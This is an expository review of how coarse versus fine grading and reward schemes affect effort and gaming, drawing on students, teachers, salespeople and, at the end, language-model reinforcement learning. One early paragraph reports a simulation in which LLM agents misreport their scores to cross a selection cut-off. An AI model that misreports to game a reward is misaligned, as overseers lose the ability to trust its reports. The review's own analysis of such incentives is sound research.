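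Pass/fail grading causes more inflation than exact scores if many students score just below the pass mark, and less if the mark falls in a gap where few students score. A small fixed penalty for inflating, such as guilt equivalent to losing 0.03, would stop all gaming of exact scores, because half a point of inflation brings a net gain of only 0.025. The same penalty would hardly affect students just below a pass mark.

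Pass/fail can lead to less cheating than exact scoring when students can get full marks from any starting point, such as by buying the answers. Under pass/fail, everyone below 60 would buy them at a price of either 2 or 8. Under exact scoring, everyone below 80 would buy them at a price of 2, but only students below 20 would at a price of 8. Fine scores therefore discourage expensive cheating better than cheap cheating.

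*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulates a platform that selects the agents with the highest reports. Among agents just below the cut-off that could cross it by misreporting, misreporting was the best choice in 100% of cases when selection was the only reward. Adding a smooth penalty for inaccurate reports lowered the figure to 28%. Misreporting was still sometimes the best choice because the penalty for a small misreport is tiny, while crossing the cut-off brings the whole reward.

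### Responding less to scores that people can inflate

Exact scores keep students in order only if everyone inflates by the same amount. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study what happens when some people are better at gaming than others. An evaluator sees a score x and assigns a reward y, which should match the person's honest score η as closely as possible:

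y = βx + β₀

x = η + mβγ

Here β is the weight the evaluator gives to the score, γ is the person's gaming ability, and m is how easy the score is to manipulate. A larger β makes rewards respond more to scores, but it also makes people inflate their scores more, so differences in gaming ability account for more of the differences in scores.

Frankel and Kartik consider a case where m = 1, and honest scores and gaming ability are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. If β₀ corrects for average inflation, giving scores a weight of β produces an average squared error of (1 − β)² + β⁴. Taking scores at face value (β = 1) gives an error of 1, the same as ignoring them (β = 0). An evaluator who keeps re-estimating the best weight from the latest scores will settle at 0.68, with an error of 0.32. A lower weight of 0.59 reduces the error to 0.29.

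Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely reduces accuracy on the scores people currently submit, because 0.68 is the best response to those scores. But even a slight cut reduces gaming, which makes the scores more informative. The evaluator has to commit to the lower weight in advance, because a weight of 0.74 would fit the scores better once they are in, and people who expect the evaluator to switch to it will inflate their scores more.

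This supports lowering the stakes rather than using fewer levels, since the reward still varies with every point of the score. Frankel and Kartik consider only linear rules, so they do not show that such rules beat cut-offs. Their advice can also reverse if the evaluator values the ability to game, as when skill at preparing for a test predicts later success. In the same example, if gaming ability makes up more than 38% of what the evaluator wants to reward, the best weight on the score is higher than the weight where re-estimation settles.

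### Pass marks that allow for falsification

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) models a regulator whose only choice is to approve or reject products, such as cars in an emissions test, when manufacturers can secretly falsify what the test measures. Suppose cars deserve scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, the regulator wants to approve those that deserve 60 or more, and approval is worth 1 to the manufacturer.

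If faking costs 0.05 a point, manufacturers will fake up to 20 points to gain approval. A pass mark of 60 would therefore let in every car that deserves a score above 40. A pass mark of 80 lets in exactly the cars that deserve above 60, as the regulator wants, but makers of cars that deserve between 60 and 80 have to pay to fake the difference.

If faking costs only 0.02 a point, manufacturers will fake up to 50 points, so even a pass mark of 100 lets in every car with a true score above 50. The best test then approves cars with a probability that is zero up to a score of 50 and rises by 2 percentage points per point after that, reaching 100% at a score of 100. Each faked point costs as much as it gains, so makers of bad cars have no reason to fake. A car with a true score of 55 has a 10% chance of approval, whereas a fixed pass mark of 100 would let it in every time. Makers of good cars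 can still fake their way to 100 and certain approval.

Each verdict in this test is still pass or fail, but the expected reward rises gradually with the score, so a coarse scale does not have to create a sudden jump in the incentive to game.

A test needs only two grades when falsification is secret. When the regulator can see how much falsification there was, more grades help, because the regulator can trust a grade less when there was more falsification. In the 2018 version of the paper, Perez and Skreta describe an optimal test with one failing grade and a continuous range of passing grades. This test preserves at least half the value of full information, and a test with three grades also does well.

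*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who repeatedly tests a worker on probation and cannot commit to future decisions. A more intensive test gives a bad worker more reason to manipulate it, which limits how much the employer can learn at a time. Most of the resulting tests are one-sided, meaning each can produce a pass that leads to hiring or a failure that leads to firing, but not both.

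## Studies of students: effort under pass/fail, letter and numerical grades

It is hard to test the economic models on real students because schools rarely change only the number of grades. A new scale may also raise the pass mark, make top grades harder to get or change how grades are averaged. Researchers also measure different outcomes. They count practice questions to measure effort, compare exam results to get some idea of learning, and use surveys to measure stress. These outcomes may not change together, since a student might work and worry less but learn just as much.

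### Pass/fail against letters and scores

Much of the evidence on pass/fail grading comes from medical schools. *A Change to Pass/Fail Grading in the First Two Years at One Medical School* (Bloodgood et al., 2009) compared a University of Virginia class that received letter grades in its first two years with one graded pass/fail. The pass/fail class reported better well-being during the first three semesters. The classes did not differ significantly in attendance, course performance or scores on the national licensing exam. But students' numerical scores on that exam mattered for their careers, so both classes had a reason to aim well above a pass.

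That reason largely disappeared in January 2022, when Step 1 of the exam, a test of basic medical science, became pass/fail. Denton and Gray (2026), in *Change in Medical Student Preparation for USMLE Step 1 after the Transition*, tracked 449 students on a joint Australian and American programme. Students had to pass a readiness test in early November before sitting Step 1 in December or January. The table shows how many practice questions the average student completed.

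| Period | Step 1 scored (2019–2021) | Step 1 pass/fail (2022–2024) |
|---|---|---|
| July to October | 2,031 | 2,553 |
| November and December | 1,702 | 1,088 |
| Total | 3,733 | 3,641 |

Students in the pass/fail years did almost the same number of questions in total, but 26% more before the readiness test and 36% fewer in the last two months. (Denton and Gray describe the 36% as a fall from November to December, but their monthly figures show that it is the gap between the two cohorts.) A single cut-off should produce the later drop, because a student who has just passed a realistic rehearsal has little to gain from a higher score that nobody will see. The loss of the score alone does not explain why students did more questions before the readiness test.

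The share of these students who passed Step 1 at the first attempt fell from 97% to 93%. In the later cohort, 14 of the 193 students failed, compared with about 6 if the old rate had held. Pass rates fell nationally too. *Assessing the Impact of USMLE Step 1 Going Pass-Fail* reports a fall from 95% in 2021 to 91% in 2022 for students on American MD programmes, and from 82% to 74% for graduates of foreign medical schools taking the exam for the first time.

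Denton and Gray think the main causes of this were probably factors other than pass/fail reporting. The examiners raised the pass mark from 194 to 196 in the same month, and the students who sat the exam in 2022 had spent part of their training in the pandemic. The pass rate is also a poor measure of the effect on stronger students, who may have learned less and still passed easily.

The effect on stress seems to depend on when researchers measure it. *Strategies for Success* (Derby, Olson and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier work in which overall anxiety was similar under the two systems. However, students taking the pass/fail exam reported less stress in the months before the four to six weeks they set aside for full-time revision.

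Carnegie Mellon University's *Impacts of specifications grading on students and instructors* reports a study, run between 2023 and 2025, in which nine instructors each taught the same course twice, once grading with points and once marking every assignment "satisfactory" or "not satisfactory". The researchers randomized the order and kept the content and assignments the same. Across 661 students, they found no significant effect on performance, course grades, motivation or stress. Students who received points were more likely to say they understood how their grade was calculated and felt in control of it.

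However, only the marks on individual assignments were pass/fail. The number or type of satisfactory assignments still determined a letter grade for the course, so an A might require four satisfactory essays, ten quizzes and a project. The trial shows that coarse marks for each piece of work can do little harm when they add up to a finer grade. It did not test pass/fail course grades, and the instructors were using the new system for the first time.

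### Students who choose pass/fail

Older comparisons tend to favour letter grades. Thayer (1973), in *Do Low Grades Cause College Students to Give Up?*, found that pass/fail students earned significantly lower grades overall than students on the traditional system. A reading list from York University quotes another paper in which graded students did better on the final tests in all three studies. This may be because students taking both graded and pass/fail courses shift their effort to the graded ones. If so, the results would exaggerate how much performance drops when a school makes every course pass/fail.

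Comparisons between scales also mislead if different kinds of students choose each one. *When students are allowed to choose* studied Swedish students who could choose the grading scale for their degree project. Those who chose pass/fail had slightly higher grade averages than those who chose A–F, and said one reason was to reduce stress. Those who chose A–F wanted the extra motivation or thought they had a good chance of an A.

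During the pandemic, selection worked in the opposite direction. In spring 2020, students at Indiana University could replace a letter grade with a "pass" late in the term, when they had a good idea of how they were doing. *Blind Disclosure* (Kolb, Pease and colleagues, 2023) found that students' choices fitted a model in which they keep the letter only if they expect it to be good enough. The main analysis in the online appendix covers 46,515 course results from 23,717 students.

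Students also chose a "pass" partly to protect themselves against a bad final exam. They were less likely to keep the letter in courses where marks so far were a poor predictor of the final mark. Kolb and colleagues estimate that removing this uncertainty would raise the share who kept their letters by 2 to 4 percentage points. Because students made the choice so late, though, the data are much better evidence of who wants a coarse grade than of how hard people work for one.

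### From three passing grades to five

The largest study of finer letter grades comes from Sweden, which replaced three passing grades with five in 2011. Collins (2022), in *Essays on instruction time, grades and parental investments in education*, studied the change with Jonas Lundstedt, using records of almost 550,000 students. Students who entered eighth grade that autumn received grades on the new scale for their last two years of compulsory school.

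Swedish children start school by calendar year of birth, so those born in January 1997 received the new grades, while most of those born a few weeks earlier received the old ones. But January children are the oldest in their class, which gives them an advantage every year. In years without a change of scale, students born just after 1 January were 1.1 percentage points more likely to finish high school than those born just before. Around 1 January 1997, they were 1.6 points less likely. The estimated effect of the reform is the difference between these two gaps, which is 2.6 points because the gaps given here are rounded.

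| Outcome | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Finished high school | −2.6 | −3.3% |
| Finished an academic programme | −3.5 | −7.6% |
| Finished a science or technology programme | −2.0 | −11.9% |

Given sampling error, the first of these effects could be anywhere from about 1 to 4 points. University enrolment by the age of 21 did not clearly change, but the share of students who went on to study science or technology at university fell by 16.7%. Collins also projects a loss of about 1.8% in yearly earnings between the ages of 28 and 30, based on the students' education because they were still too young for their earnings at those ages to be observed.

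The students were also less likely to finish whatever they chose. If more accurate grades had steered some of them away from subjects that did not suit them, they should have been more likely to finish. In that case, having fewer science students would not necessarily have been a bad result.

To find out why, Collins compared survey answers from Sweden with those from Denmark and Norway, where the scale had not changed. Swedish students with the new grades became less likely to say they did well at school, and more likely to report pressure from schoolwork and trouble sleeping. Collins and Lundstedt name discouragement as the likely cause in the published version, *The effects of more informative grading on student outcomes* (2024). If many teenagers overestimate their ability, a more informative grade will disappoint more of them than it encourages.

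This partly conflicts with the model by Micha and colleagues, in which finer grades discourage students less at first. But students in that model start with an accurate idea of their abilities. A vague grade might be better for an overconfident student's motivation.

Another possible explanation is that the reform also made the top grades harder to get. Excellent work on some requirements could previously make up for weaker work on others, but the new rules made students meet every requirement for a grade. A student who reached the top standard on three requirements and the middle standard on a fourth would probably have received the highest grade before 2011, but a B afterwards. The standard for passing stayed the same.

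The government introduced new syllabuses at about the same time, but students born in 1996 also had them for a year, and a separate check found no effect from them. The harder top grades are a bigger problem, because some of the discouragement may have come from stricter grading, and the study cannot separate that from the effect of the two extra levels. Collins also did not observe how much students studied, so any loss of effort has to be inferred from what happened years later.

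Collins also describes a small experiment by Jalava and colleagues (2015), who told Swedish sixth-graders just before a test how it would be graded. Students who expected a letter from A to F did better than students who expected a score from 0 to 22, but the difference was not statistically significant. The design isolates the motivating effect of expecting a grade from any effect of receiving one.

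A system with no grades is at the far end of the range. Sweden gradually stopped issuing written report cards in elementary school under a 1982 reform. Sjögren (2010), in *Graded children*, compared people born between 1954 and 1974 and found some evidence that grades had increased girls' years of education, but no significant average effect on boys.

### Effort near a cut-off

In models like Dubey and Geanakoplos's, letter grades motivate people who have a realistic chance of crossing a cut-off. This is fairly easy to test because students go into a final exam at different distances from the next grade. In *The Effect of Nonlinear Incentives on Performance*, Gerald Oettinger (2002) used data from a large introductory economics course with fixed cut-offs. Students on the border between two grades did better on the final than otherwise expected, and course totals clustered just above the cut-offs.

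*Grades as incentives* (Grant and Green, 2013) tested the same idea in several courses at two universities and found no evidence for it. Perhaps students do not know exactly where they stand, or cannot turn a few more days of work into a noticeably better exam. The response may also depend on the course, in which case both results could be right.

Clustering alone is weak evidence of effort, because teachers can also cause it. At Indiana University, more than half of the final scores from 89.9 up to 90 earned an A−, although the nominal cut-off was 90. Better performance on the exam itself is stronger evidence of effort.

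A cut-off could also affect students afterwards, if a B+ encourages someone whom a B would have disappointed. *The Impact of Letter Grades on Student Effort, Course Selection, and Major Choice* (Main and Ost, 2014) compared students in economics courses who scored just above and just below the cut-offs, and so got different letters for almost the same score. It found no evidence that the better letter changed how hard students worked later or whether they went on to major in economics. If grades did discourage the students in Sweden, it probably took more than a single borderline grade.

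### Numerical scales and the weight of a zero

In *Relative impacts of different grade-scales on student success in introductory physics*, Webb, Paul and Chessey (2020) examined 95 physics classes at the University of California, Davis, from 2003 to 2012. Instructors used what the researchers call a 4-point scale in 56 classes and a 10-point scale in 39. Classes on the 10-point scale gave 5.3 times as many course grades below C−, the level at which students may repeat the course. This difference has little to do with the number of levels in each scale.

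Each letter from A to D covers one point on both the 4-point scale, which actually runs from 0 to 4.5, and the 10-point scale. An F covers 0 to 6 on the 10-point scale, compared with 0 to 0.5 on the 4-point scale, so a failed answer can pull the average down much further on the 10-point scale.

Suppose a student earns a B+, an A and a B− on three exam questions and leaves a fourth blank. Webb and colleagues calculate that the average is 2.45 on the 4-point scale, a C+, but 6.58 on the 10-point scale, a D. The lowest C− is 1.5 on the 4-point scale and 7 on the 10-point scale, so a blank answer, which scores zero, falls 1.5 points below a C− on the first and 7 points below on the second. A typical A is 2.5 points above the lowest C− on both scales, so one A is enough to offset a blank on the 4-point scale, but it takes three on the 10-point scale.

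The researchers checked this by recalculating the grades in eight of the 10-point classes. They converted every mark to the 4-point scale, keeping each F as an F, and averaged the marks again. The share of students who failed, with a grade below C−, fell from 8.3% to 1.3%, even though their exam answers and letter marks were the same.

In practice, the 10-point scale was no finer than the other scale, even though it had more levels. Instructors almost always marked to at most one decimal place, which gave them 101 possible marks on the 10-point scale, compared with 46 on the other. But they rarely used most of the extra marks. Eleven marks accounted for 80% of those given on the 10-point scale, while it took at least 13 to reach 80% on the other.

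Other differences between the classes explain little of the gap. Seven instructors used both scales at different times, and each failed at least four times as many students on the 10-point scale. Adjusting for students' earlier grades made little difference. Instructors also gave more low marks on the 10-point scale, where non-zero F's made up 16% of the average student's marks, compared with 4% on the other scale. But most of the failures disappeared in the recalculation, which kept all those F's, so the averaging must have mattered more. The study covers two courses in one department, and nobody assigned the scales at random.

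Students left about the same share of questions blank on either scale, although a blank lowered a grade much more on the 10-point scale. Webb and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence that harsher zeros do not get students to attempt more questions. They did not measure learning. Average course grades were close on the two scales, and the 10-point classes also had about 20% more A's, so the larger number of fails does not mean that students there knew less physics.

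Some schools reduce the weight of a fail by raising every very low mark to a minimum, usually 50%, and leaving the other marks alone. Young, Matz and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the weight of low exam scores may raise average grades*, tried other adjustments on the records of about 6,000 physics students at the University of Michigan. Dropping each student's lowest midterm raised grades the most, and students with lower grades gained more. The calculation assumes that nobody would have studied differently. Some instructors doubted this assumption, since students who were happy with their earlier marks could skip the last midterm without penalty.

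The Michigan exams also show that a test with few possible scores limits how fine its grades can be. The course used plus and minus grades, but many midterms had only about 15 points, awarded in whole numbers. On a 15-point exam, no score corresponded to a B+, a B− or a D+, so adding those grades to the scale gave students no extra information about that exam.

### When the stakes change and the scale does not

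Several other reforms changed how much grades mattered. In 1999 the city of Stockholm began to admit students to high schools strictly by grades instead of by where they lived. Neighbouring municipalities used the same grading scale but kept their old admission rules. *Student achievement rises when grades matter more* (Uppsala University, 2021) describes research by the economist Lucas Tilley, which found that students' achievement rose when admission depended on grades.

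Business schools with grade non-disclosure policies still give MBA students detailed grades, but the students cannot show them to employers. Floyd, Lee and Tomar (2022), in *Making the Grade (But Not Disclosing It)*, found that non-disclosure weakened the link between students' grades and how desirable their employers were. This policy lowers the reward for a good grade without making the feedback coarser, whereas a move to pass/fail usually makes both the reward and the feedback coarser.

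A Danish reform converted high school students' existing grades to a new scale, which raised some averages and lowered others. Hvidman and Sievertsen, in *High-Stakes Grades and Student Behavior*, found that students whose averages fell did better on later assessments and were more likely to complete a university programme. Because the drop came from a conversion rule, it gave them no new information about their ability, but it meant they needed higher grades later to reach the same final average.

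How strictly teachers grade also matters, and the effect depends on where on the scale they are lenient. Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026), in *Easy A's, Less Pay*, found that students whose teachers inflated grades on average had lower test scores later, were less likely to finish high school and eventually earned less. When teachers were lenient about who passed, fewer students had to repeat a year and more finished high school, with little long-run effect either way. Two schools that use the same five letter grades could therefore get quite different results.

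### Where the studies agree and where they conflict

The studies agree most about the effect of stakes. Students did better when Stockholm made grades count for more and when a Danish conversion rule lowered their averages, and medical students made less effort once extra points on Step 1 stopped counting. The evidence that the number of grade levels matters in itself is much weaker. The two studies that came closest to changing only the number of levels, the Carnegie Mellon trial and the experiment with sixth-graders, found no significant difference in performance. Sweden's reform had a clear effect, but it also made the top grades harder to get.

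Findings on stress mostly favour coarser grades. Virginia's students felt better under pass/fail, and Swedish students felt more pressure with five passing grades than with three. Carnegie Mellon's students reported no difference, perhaps because they were still working towards a letter grade. None of these studies shows that lower stress led to more learning.

The studies conflict most sharply over how students respond to lower grades, which seem to have motivated students in Denmark and discouraged them in Sweden. This may be because Danish students could blame the conversion rule, while Swedish students had reason to take the grade personally. If so, a finer scale can reduce effort because students believe the grades. Oettinger's disagreement with Grant and Green is harder to explain, and it concerns the mechanism on which the economic case for coarse grades most depends.

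## Studies of cut-offs: sorting and gaming in practice

Employers act on grades too, and they usually know far less about a student than the teacher does. In *Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals*, Pu, Abel and Carpenter (2026) measured what employers lose when grades are coarse. They gave 200 American students and recent graduates a 20-question mathematics test and picked 18 of them, a man and a woman from each of nine score bands. They then asked 926 people, about half with some hiring experience, to act as managers at an engineering firm.

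Each manager saw nine candidates who differed only in gender and letter grade. The manager offered each candidate a "wage" on the 200–800 scale of the SAT, the American college admissions test, and earned more the closer the offers came to the candidates' actual SAT mathematics scores. Some managers saw nine grades, from C− to A+. Others saw the same candidates sorted into three grades, either B− to B+ or A− to A+. All the managers knew about the three scales and knew that each put roughly equal numbers of candidates in every grade.

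| | C− to A+ (nine grades) | B− to B+ (three grades) | A− to A+ (three grades) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight that managers put on the grade | 92% | 57% | 73% |
| Offers to the top third, compared with nine grades | – | −39 | −18 |
| Offers to the bottom third, compared with nine grades | – | +51 | +63 |

Managers put the rest of the weight on what they already believed about the candidates. With only three grades, the gap between offers to strong and weak candidates narrowed, and weak candidates gained more than strong ones lost.

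Using three grades instead of nine reduced overall accuracy only slightly. Offers were off by an average of 22% of the average wage with nine grades, and by about 1.5 percentage points more with three. The loss was small partly because the test was only a rough guide to SAT scores, with a correlation of 0.54. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, exact test scores would remove only 29% of the squared error that managers would make by offering everyone the average. Nine equally common grades would remove 28%, and three would remove 23%. Coarsening a more accurate test would reduce accuracy more.

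Managers also trusted the grades too much. Pu and colleagues calculate that a manager who allowed for the weak correlation would have given the grade a weight of about 25%, whichever scale was used. Managers came closer to that weight with coarser grades, but their offers still got worse because the grades contained less information.

Managers partly made up for the missing information with their prior beliefs about men and women. With nine grades, a manager who expected men to outscore women by 10 points offered men about 3 points more for the same grade. With grades from A− to A+, the difference was about 6 points. Some managers expected women to do better, so the average gap between men's and women's offers did not widen significantly.

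### What the label adds

The two three-grade scales carried the same information, and managers placed the cut-offs at almost the same test scores on both. But they guessed that a candidate with an A+ had scored 90% and one with a B+ had scored 86%. Offers on the A scale were on average 12 to 14 points higher than on either of the other scales. This premium comes from the name of the grade, not the number of levels. It also gives schools a reason to inflate grades even when employers know about it.

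Labels can also affect students' own choices. Massachusetts reports school test results as a score and a label, such as "Proficient" or "Advanced". *The Impact of Test Score Labels on Human-Capital Investment Decisions* (Papay, Murnane and Willett, 2016) compared students with nearly equal scores on either side of a cut-off. Urban students from low-income families were more likely to go to college if they got the better label, even though they could also see their scores.

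Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students can take for college credit, report only a whole number from 1 to 5. *Shifting College Majors in Response to Advanced Placement Exam Scores* (Avery, Gurantz and colleagues, 2018) used the finer scores behind those numbers to compare students near the cut-offs. Students who just reached the next number were about 5% more likely to major in the subject than students who just missed it. The higher number can also bring college credit, so encouragement may not be the only cause. Main and Ost found no such effect for letter grades in economics courses, perhaps because students who have taken a whole course have better evidence to go on than the letter.

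### Easy A's at Cornell

Employers can interpret a coarse grade better if they know how leniently the course was graded. Cornell University began publishing each course's median grade online in 1998. It did not add the medians to transcripts until years later, so at first they were more useful to students choosing courses than to employers. Bar, Kadiyali and Zussman (2009), in *Grade Information and Grade Inflation*, found that students moved towards leniently graded courses, though the strongest students did so less. This shift added to the rise in grades at Cornell, where the letter scale had not changed.

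Teachers may respond to this kind of disclosure too. In the model in *Degrading the Grade*, once students can compare courses, instructors who want more students grade more leniently and those who want fewer grade more harshly, so an A becomes a less consistent signal. The differences can be large even without a change in policy. In spring 2025, one instructor of introductory microeconomics at North Carolina State University gave A's to 17% of the class, and another gave them to more than 80%. *Degrading the Grade* favours penalizing instructors for straying from the department's average, which narrows the differences without changing the average.

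Grade inflation also makes a scale coarser without removing any letters, because more of the grades that employers see come from the top of the scale. At Harvard, A's rose from 24% of grades in 2005 to 60% in 2025.

### Teachers at the pass mark

New York's high school exit exams, the Regents Examinations, are scored from 0 to 100, but two scores used to matter far more than the rest. Older students needed 55 in each of five core subjects for the lowest diploma and 65 for the standard one. Teachers at the students' own schools marked the exams.

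Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied 1.6 million exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of scores, leaving out those near the pass marks, and used it to estimate how many students would have received each score without manipulation. Fewer students than predicted scored just below a pass mark, and more scored at or just above it. The researchers estimate that teachers inflated 44% of the exams that would have fallen just short, or about 6% of all exams. Andrews (2016) reports that students were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times in history.

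Extra studying could not have produced this pattern. Only the markers had the chart that converted raw marks into final scores, so students had almost no way of aiming for exactly 65. Younger pupils in the city took tests that also had important cut-offs, but the state marked those tests centrally, and the scores do not jump at the cut-offs.

The best evidence comes from two reforms. Until 2011, the state required teachers to mark mathematics and science exams a second time if the score was between 60 and 64. When it ended this rule, score inflation fell by about 80%. In 2012 teachers from other schools took over the marking, and the jump at the pass mark disappeared. The rescoring rule was meant to make scores more accurate, but it applied only to exams that had narrowly failed, so any corrections teachers made raised the score, and they stopped once the student passed.

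Teachers could often lift a score over the pass mark easily. One extra point on an English essay typically added four points to the final score, enough to turn a 63 into a 67. Teachers seem to have been more reluctant to alter multiple-choice answers. A 2001 chemistry exam with only multiple-choice questions still shows jumps at the pass marks, but they are smaller than those on similar exams.

Dee and colleagues think teachers inflated scores mostly to spare students the consequences of failing. Pressure on schools does not explain the inflation. Teachers inflated 60% of the near misses in 2001 and 2002, before the city or the federal government rated schools on these results, and 42% after both had started to. In an experiment that paid staff for meeting targets based partly on Regents results, the rate was 41% in schools with the payments and 44% in the others.

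Teachers who inflated scores helped some students. An inflated score raised a student's chance of finishing high school by about 17 percentage points, but it lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10 points, probably because students who fail have to go back and learn the basics. The pass mark therefore changed what students did next, and a teacher who inflated a score could not choose which of the two effects the student would get.

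### Pupils near the line

A school can also raise its pass rate honestly, by teaching the pupils who are close to passing. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied Chicago's schools after two reforms, one introduced by the district in 1996 and the other by the federal No Child Left Behind Act in 2002, that judged schools by how many pupils reached a set standard. After both, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest.

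The difficulty of the standard varied between school years and between reforms, so Neal and Schanzenbach could check whether the gains changed with it. Their results suggest that teachers gave more attention to pupils near the current standard. The pupils in the middle may well have learned more, so this differs from adding a point to an essay. However, the pass rate would have exaggerated the school's overall improvement because it ignored pupils too far behind to pass.

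Oettinger found the same concentration of effort among economics students on the border between two grades. In Chicago, though, it was teachers who responded to the cut-off, and the pupils who lost out had no say in it.

### Bonuses and commissions

Sales pay allows a more direct comparison, because firms sometimes replace a coarse reward with a fine one. Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) persuaded a pharmaceutical company in an emerging market to make this switch in 458 sales territories. Until October 2008, salespeople earned a fixed bonus if their territory's sales reached a quarterly quota. After that, they earned a commission on every sale above a lower quota. The researchers set the new quota so that salespeople who reached the old quota would earn the same as before.

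Sales rose by about 24%, after adjustments for season, territory and other differences. But the quota was also lower, and 60% of salespeople met it, compared with 14% under the bonus. Some of the increase may therefore have come from the easier target rather than the finer reward. The company also switched every territory at once, so there was no control group.

Kishore and colleagues looked at the last month of each quarter together with the month after it to separate timing games from changes in effort. A salesperson who works harder in March adds sales, while one who persuades a pharmacy to order in March instead of April only moves sales from April to March.

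Under the bonus, territories that had already met their quota sold about a third less than expected in the last month of the quarter, and about a third more than expected in the following month. Their salespeople were holding sales back to count towards the next bonus. Salespeople with no realistic chance of the bonus did the same on a smaller scale. Territories that had reached between a third and two thirds of the quota sold 5% more in the last month but 11% less in the month after, which suggests that salespeople had brought orders forward. Territories even closer to the quota sold 16% more with no clear fall afterwards, so most of their increase was probably real effort.

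These patterns largely disappeared under the commission, but another problem got worse. Salespeople were supposed to visit both pharmacies, which order drugs, and doctors, whose prescriptions help the company in the long run but bring few immediate sales.

| Average visits a day | Bonus | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacies | 4.92 | 6.74 |
| Doctors | 10.08 | 7.93 |
| Doctors, before reaching the quota | 8.02 | 8.50 |
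| Doctors, after reaching the quota | 12.98 | 6.86 |

The last two rows cover only salespeople who reached the quota. Under the bonus, they had nothing more to gain from sales that quarter, so they visited doctors. Under the commission, every hour with a doctor cost them money. The finer reward increased sales but reduced doctor visits, which it did not measure. The 24% increase does not show what the missed visits cost the company later.

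### When a fine reward has a bend in it

Salespeople who are paid for every sale still have a reason to manipulate when deals close if the commission rate is higher on some sales than on others. Software companies often pay a rate that rises with the salesperson's total sales for the quarter. Suppose the rate is 5% on the first $1 million and 10% after that. A salesperson with four $500,000 deals earns $100,000 by closing one in each quarter, and $150,000 by closing all four in the same quarter.

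Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a large software company that paid its staff this way. According to Kwak (2014), in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, the study covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average value of about $350,000. For each deal, Larkin calculated what the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later, and compared this with the customer's discount. Salespeople gave bigger discounts when they earned more by closing in that quarter than in an adjacent one, and this cost the company 6–8% of its revenue.

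Larkin checked whether the company was charging different customers different prices, and found that this did not explain the result. Pressure from managers to close deals before the end of a quarter may also have caused discounts, but it would not by itself explain why the discounts followed each salesperson's own commission. The study does not show that the company would have earned more under another plan, since the prospect of a very high commission may also have made salespeople work harder.

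Pay at this company rose with every dollar of sales, so the gaming did not depend on a coarse scale. A point beyond which the next dollar earned more was enough to cause it. Removing such points can raise revenue. A company that abolished its sales quotas in 2009, on the advice of the economists Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair, increased its revenue by 9%, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011).

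Quotas can also distort the decisions of the people who set them. *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* (Benson, 2013) used records from 244 firms in which sales managers had quotas of their own. Managers close to their own quota had a personal reason to keep weak salespeople and lower those salespeople's quotas. Benson estimates that this incentive explains 13–15% of the decisions to retain poor performers or adjust their quotas.

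### When bunching is real

A cluster of results just above a cut-off does not prove that anyone cheated. In *Kinks as Goals*, Kuhn and Yu (2021) studied small retail sales teams whose pay included a fixed bonus and several points where the commission rate went up. Daily sales clustered at the bonus, but average sales also rose on days when a bonus or a higher rate was within reach. The teams also tended to stop where a higher rate began, even though the next sale would have paid more. They seem to have treated these points as goals.

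Energy Star labels have a similar effect on product design. In *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde found that refrigerators in the United States cluster at the energy use that just qualifies for the label. These refrigerators use less energy than ones that miss the cut-off, so the improvement is real, but many manufacturers stopped improving once they qualified. The coarse label shaped the products even though buyers could also see exact running costs on the compulsory energy label.

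### How much gaming, where, and who can see it

None of these studies compares total gaming on a coarse scale and a fine one with the same stakes. The study of the pharmaceutical company comes closest, and there the finer reward reduced one distortion and increased another. The New York exams already had a scale of 0 to 100, and teachers still added points where a point changed a student's future, so the exams are not evidence that finer scores prevent gaming. Dee and colleagues also found a small amount of manipulation at 75 and 85, which some colleges used as requirements, and little sign of it at scores with no consequences.

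That last finding is limited because their method detects only breaks in an otherwise smooth distribution. If teachers had added three points to every exam, the whole curve would have moved to the right without leaving a gap. The disappearance of the jump in 2012 therefore shows that teachers stopped raising scores to get students over the cut-off, but not whether some markers were generous across the whole scale.

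Researchers have found bias of that kind by other means. Dee and colleagues cite studies from several countries in which teachers gave better marks to girls or to students of higher social status. In southern Italy, manipulation of test scores was unrelated to a pass mark. It was more common in small classes, apparently because teachers took shortcuts when copying out the answer sheets. In Chicago, Jacob and Levitt (2003) found cheating in about 5% of elementary school classrooms by looking for suspicious strings of identical answers and sudden gains that vanished the following year. To do this, they needed students' answers to individual questions and several years of results.

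In New York, a chart of the final scores was enough to reveal score inflation and show the state where to act. Banning the rescoring of exams within a narrow band of scores removed most of the inflation before any change in who marked them.

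## Learning theory: what finer rewards add when the evaluator is accurate

The students, teachers and salespeople in these studies could see the cut-offs and plan around them. A reward affects a language model in training only through the update it produces, so much of the effect of making rewards coarser or finer follows from the training formula. In the simplest case, the evaluator makes no mistakes. It passes only correct outputs and never scores a better output below a worse one.

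### Groups without a signal

Pass/fail rewards leave GRPO nothing to compare when all the outputs to a prompt pass or all fail. The advantage formula then divides zero by zero, and standard implementations set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. If each of G outputs passes independently with probability p, the chance of such a group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 in which all outputs tie | Pairs of outputs that tie | Information per verdict |
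|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 98.0% | 0.08 bits |
| 5% | 66% | 90.5% | 0.29 bits |
| 20% | 17% | 68.0% | 0.72 bits |
| 50% | 0.8% | 50.0% | 1.00 bit |

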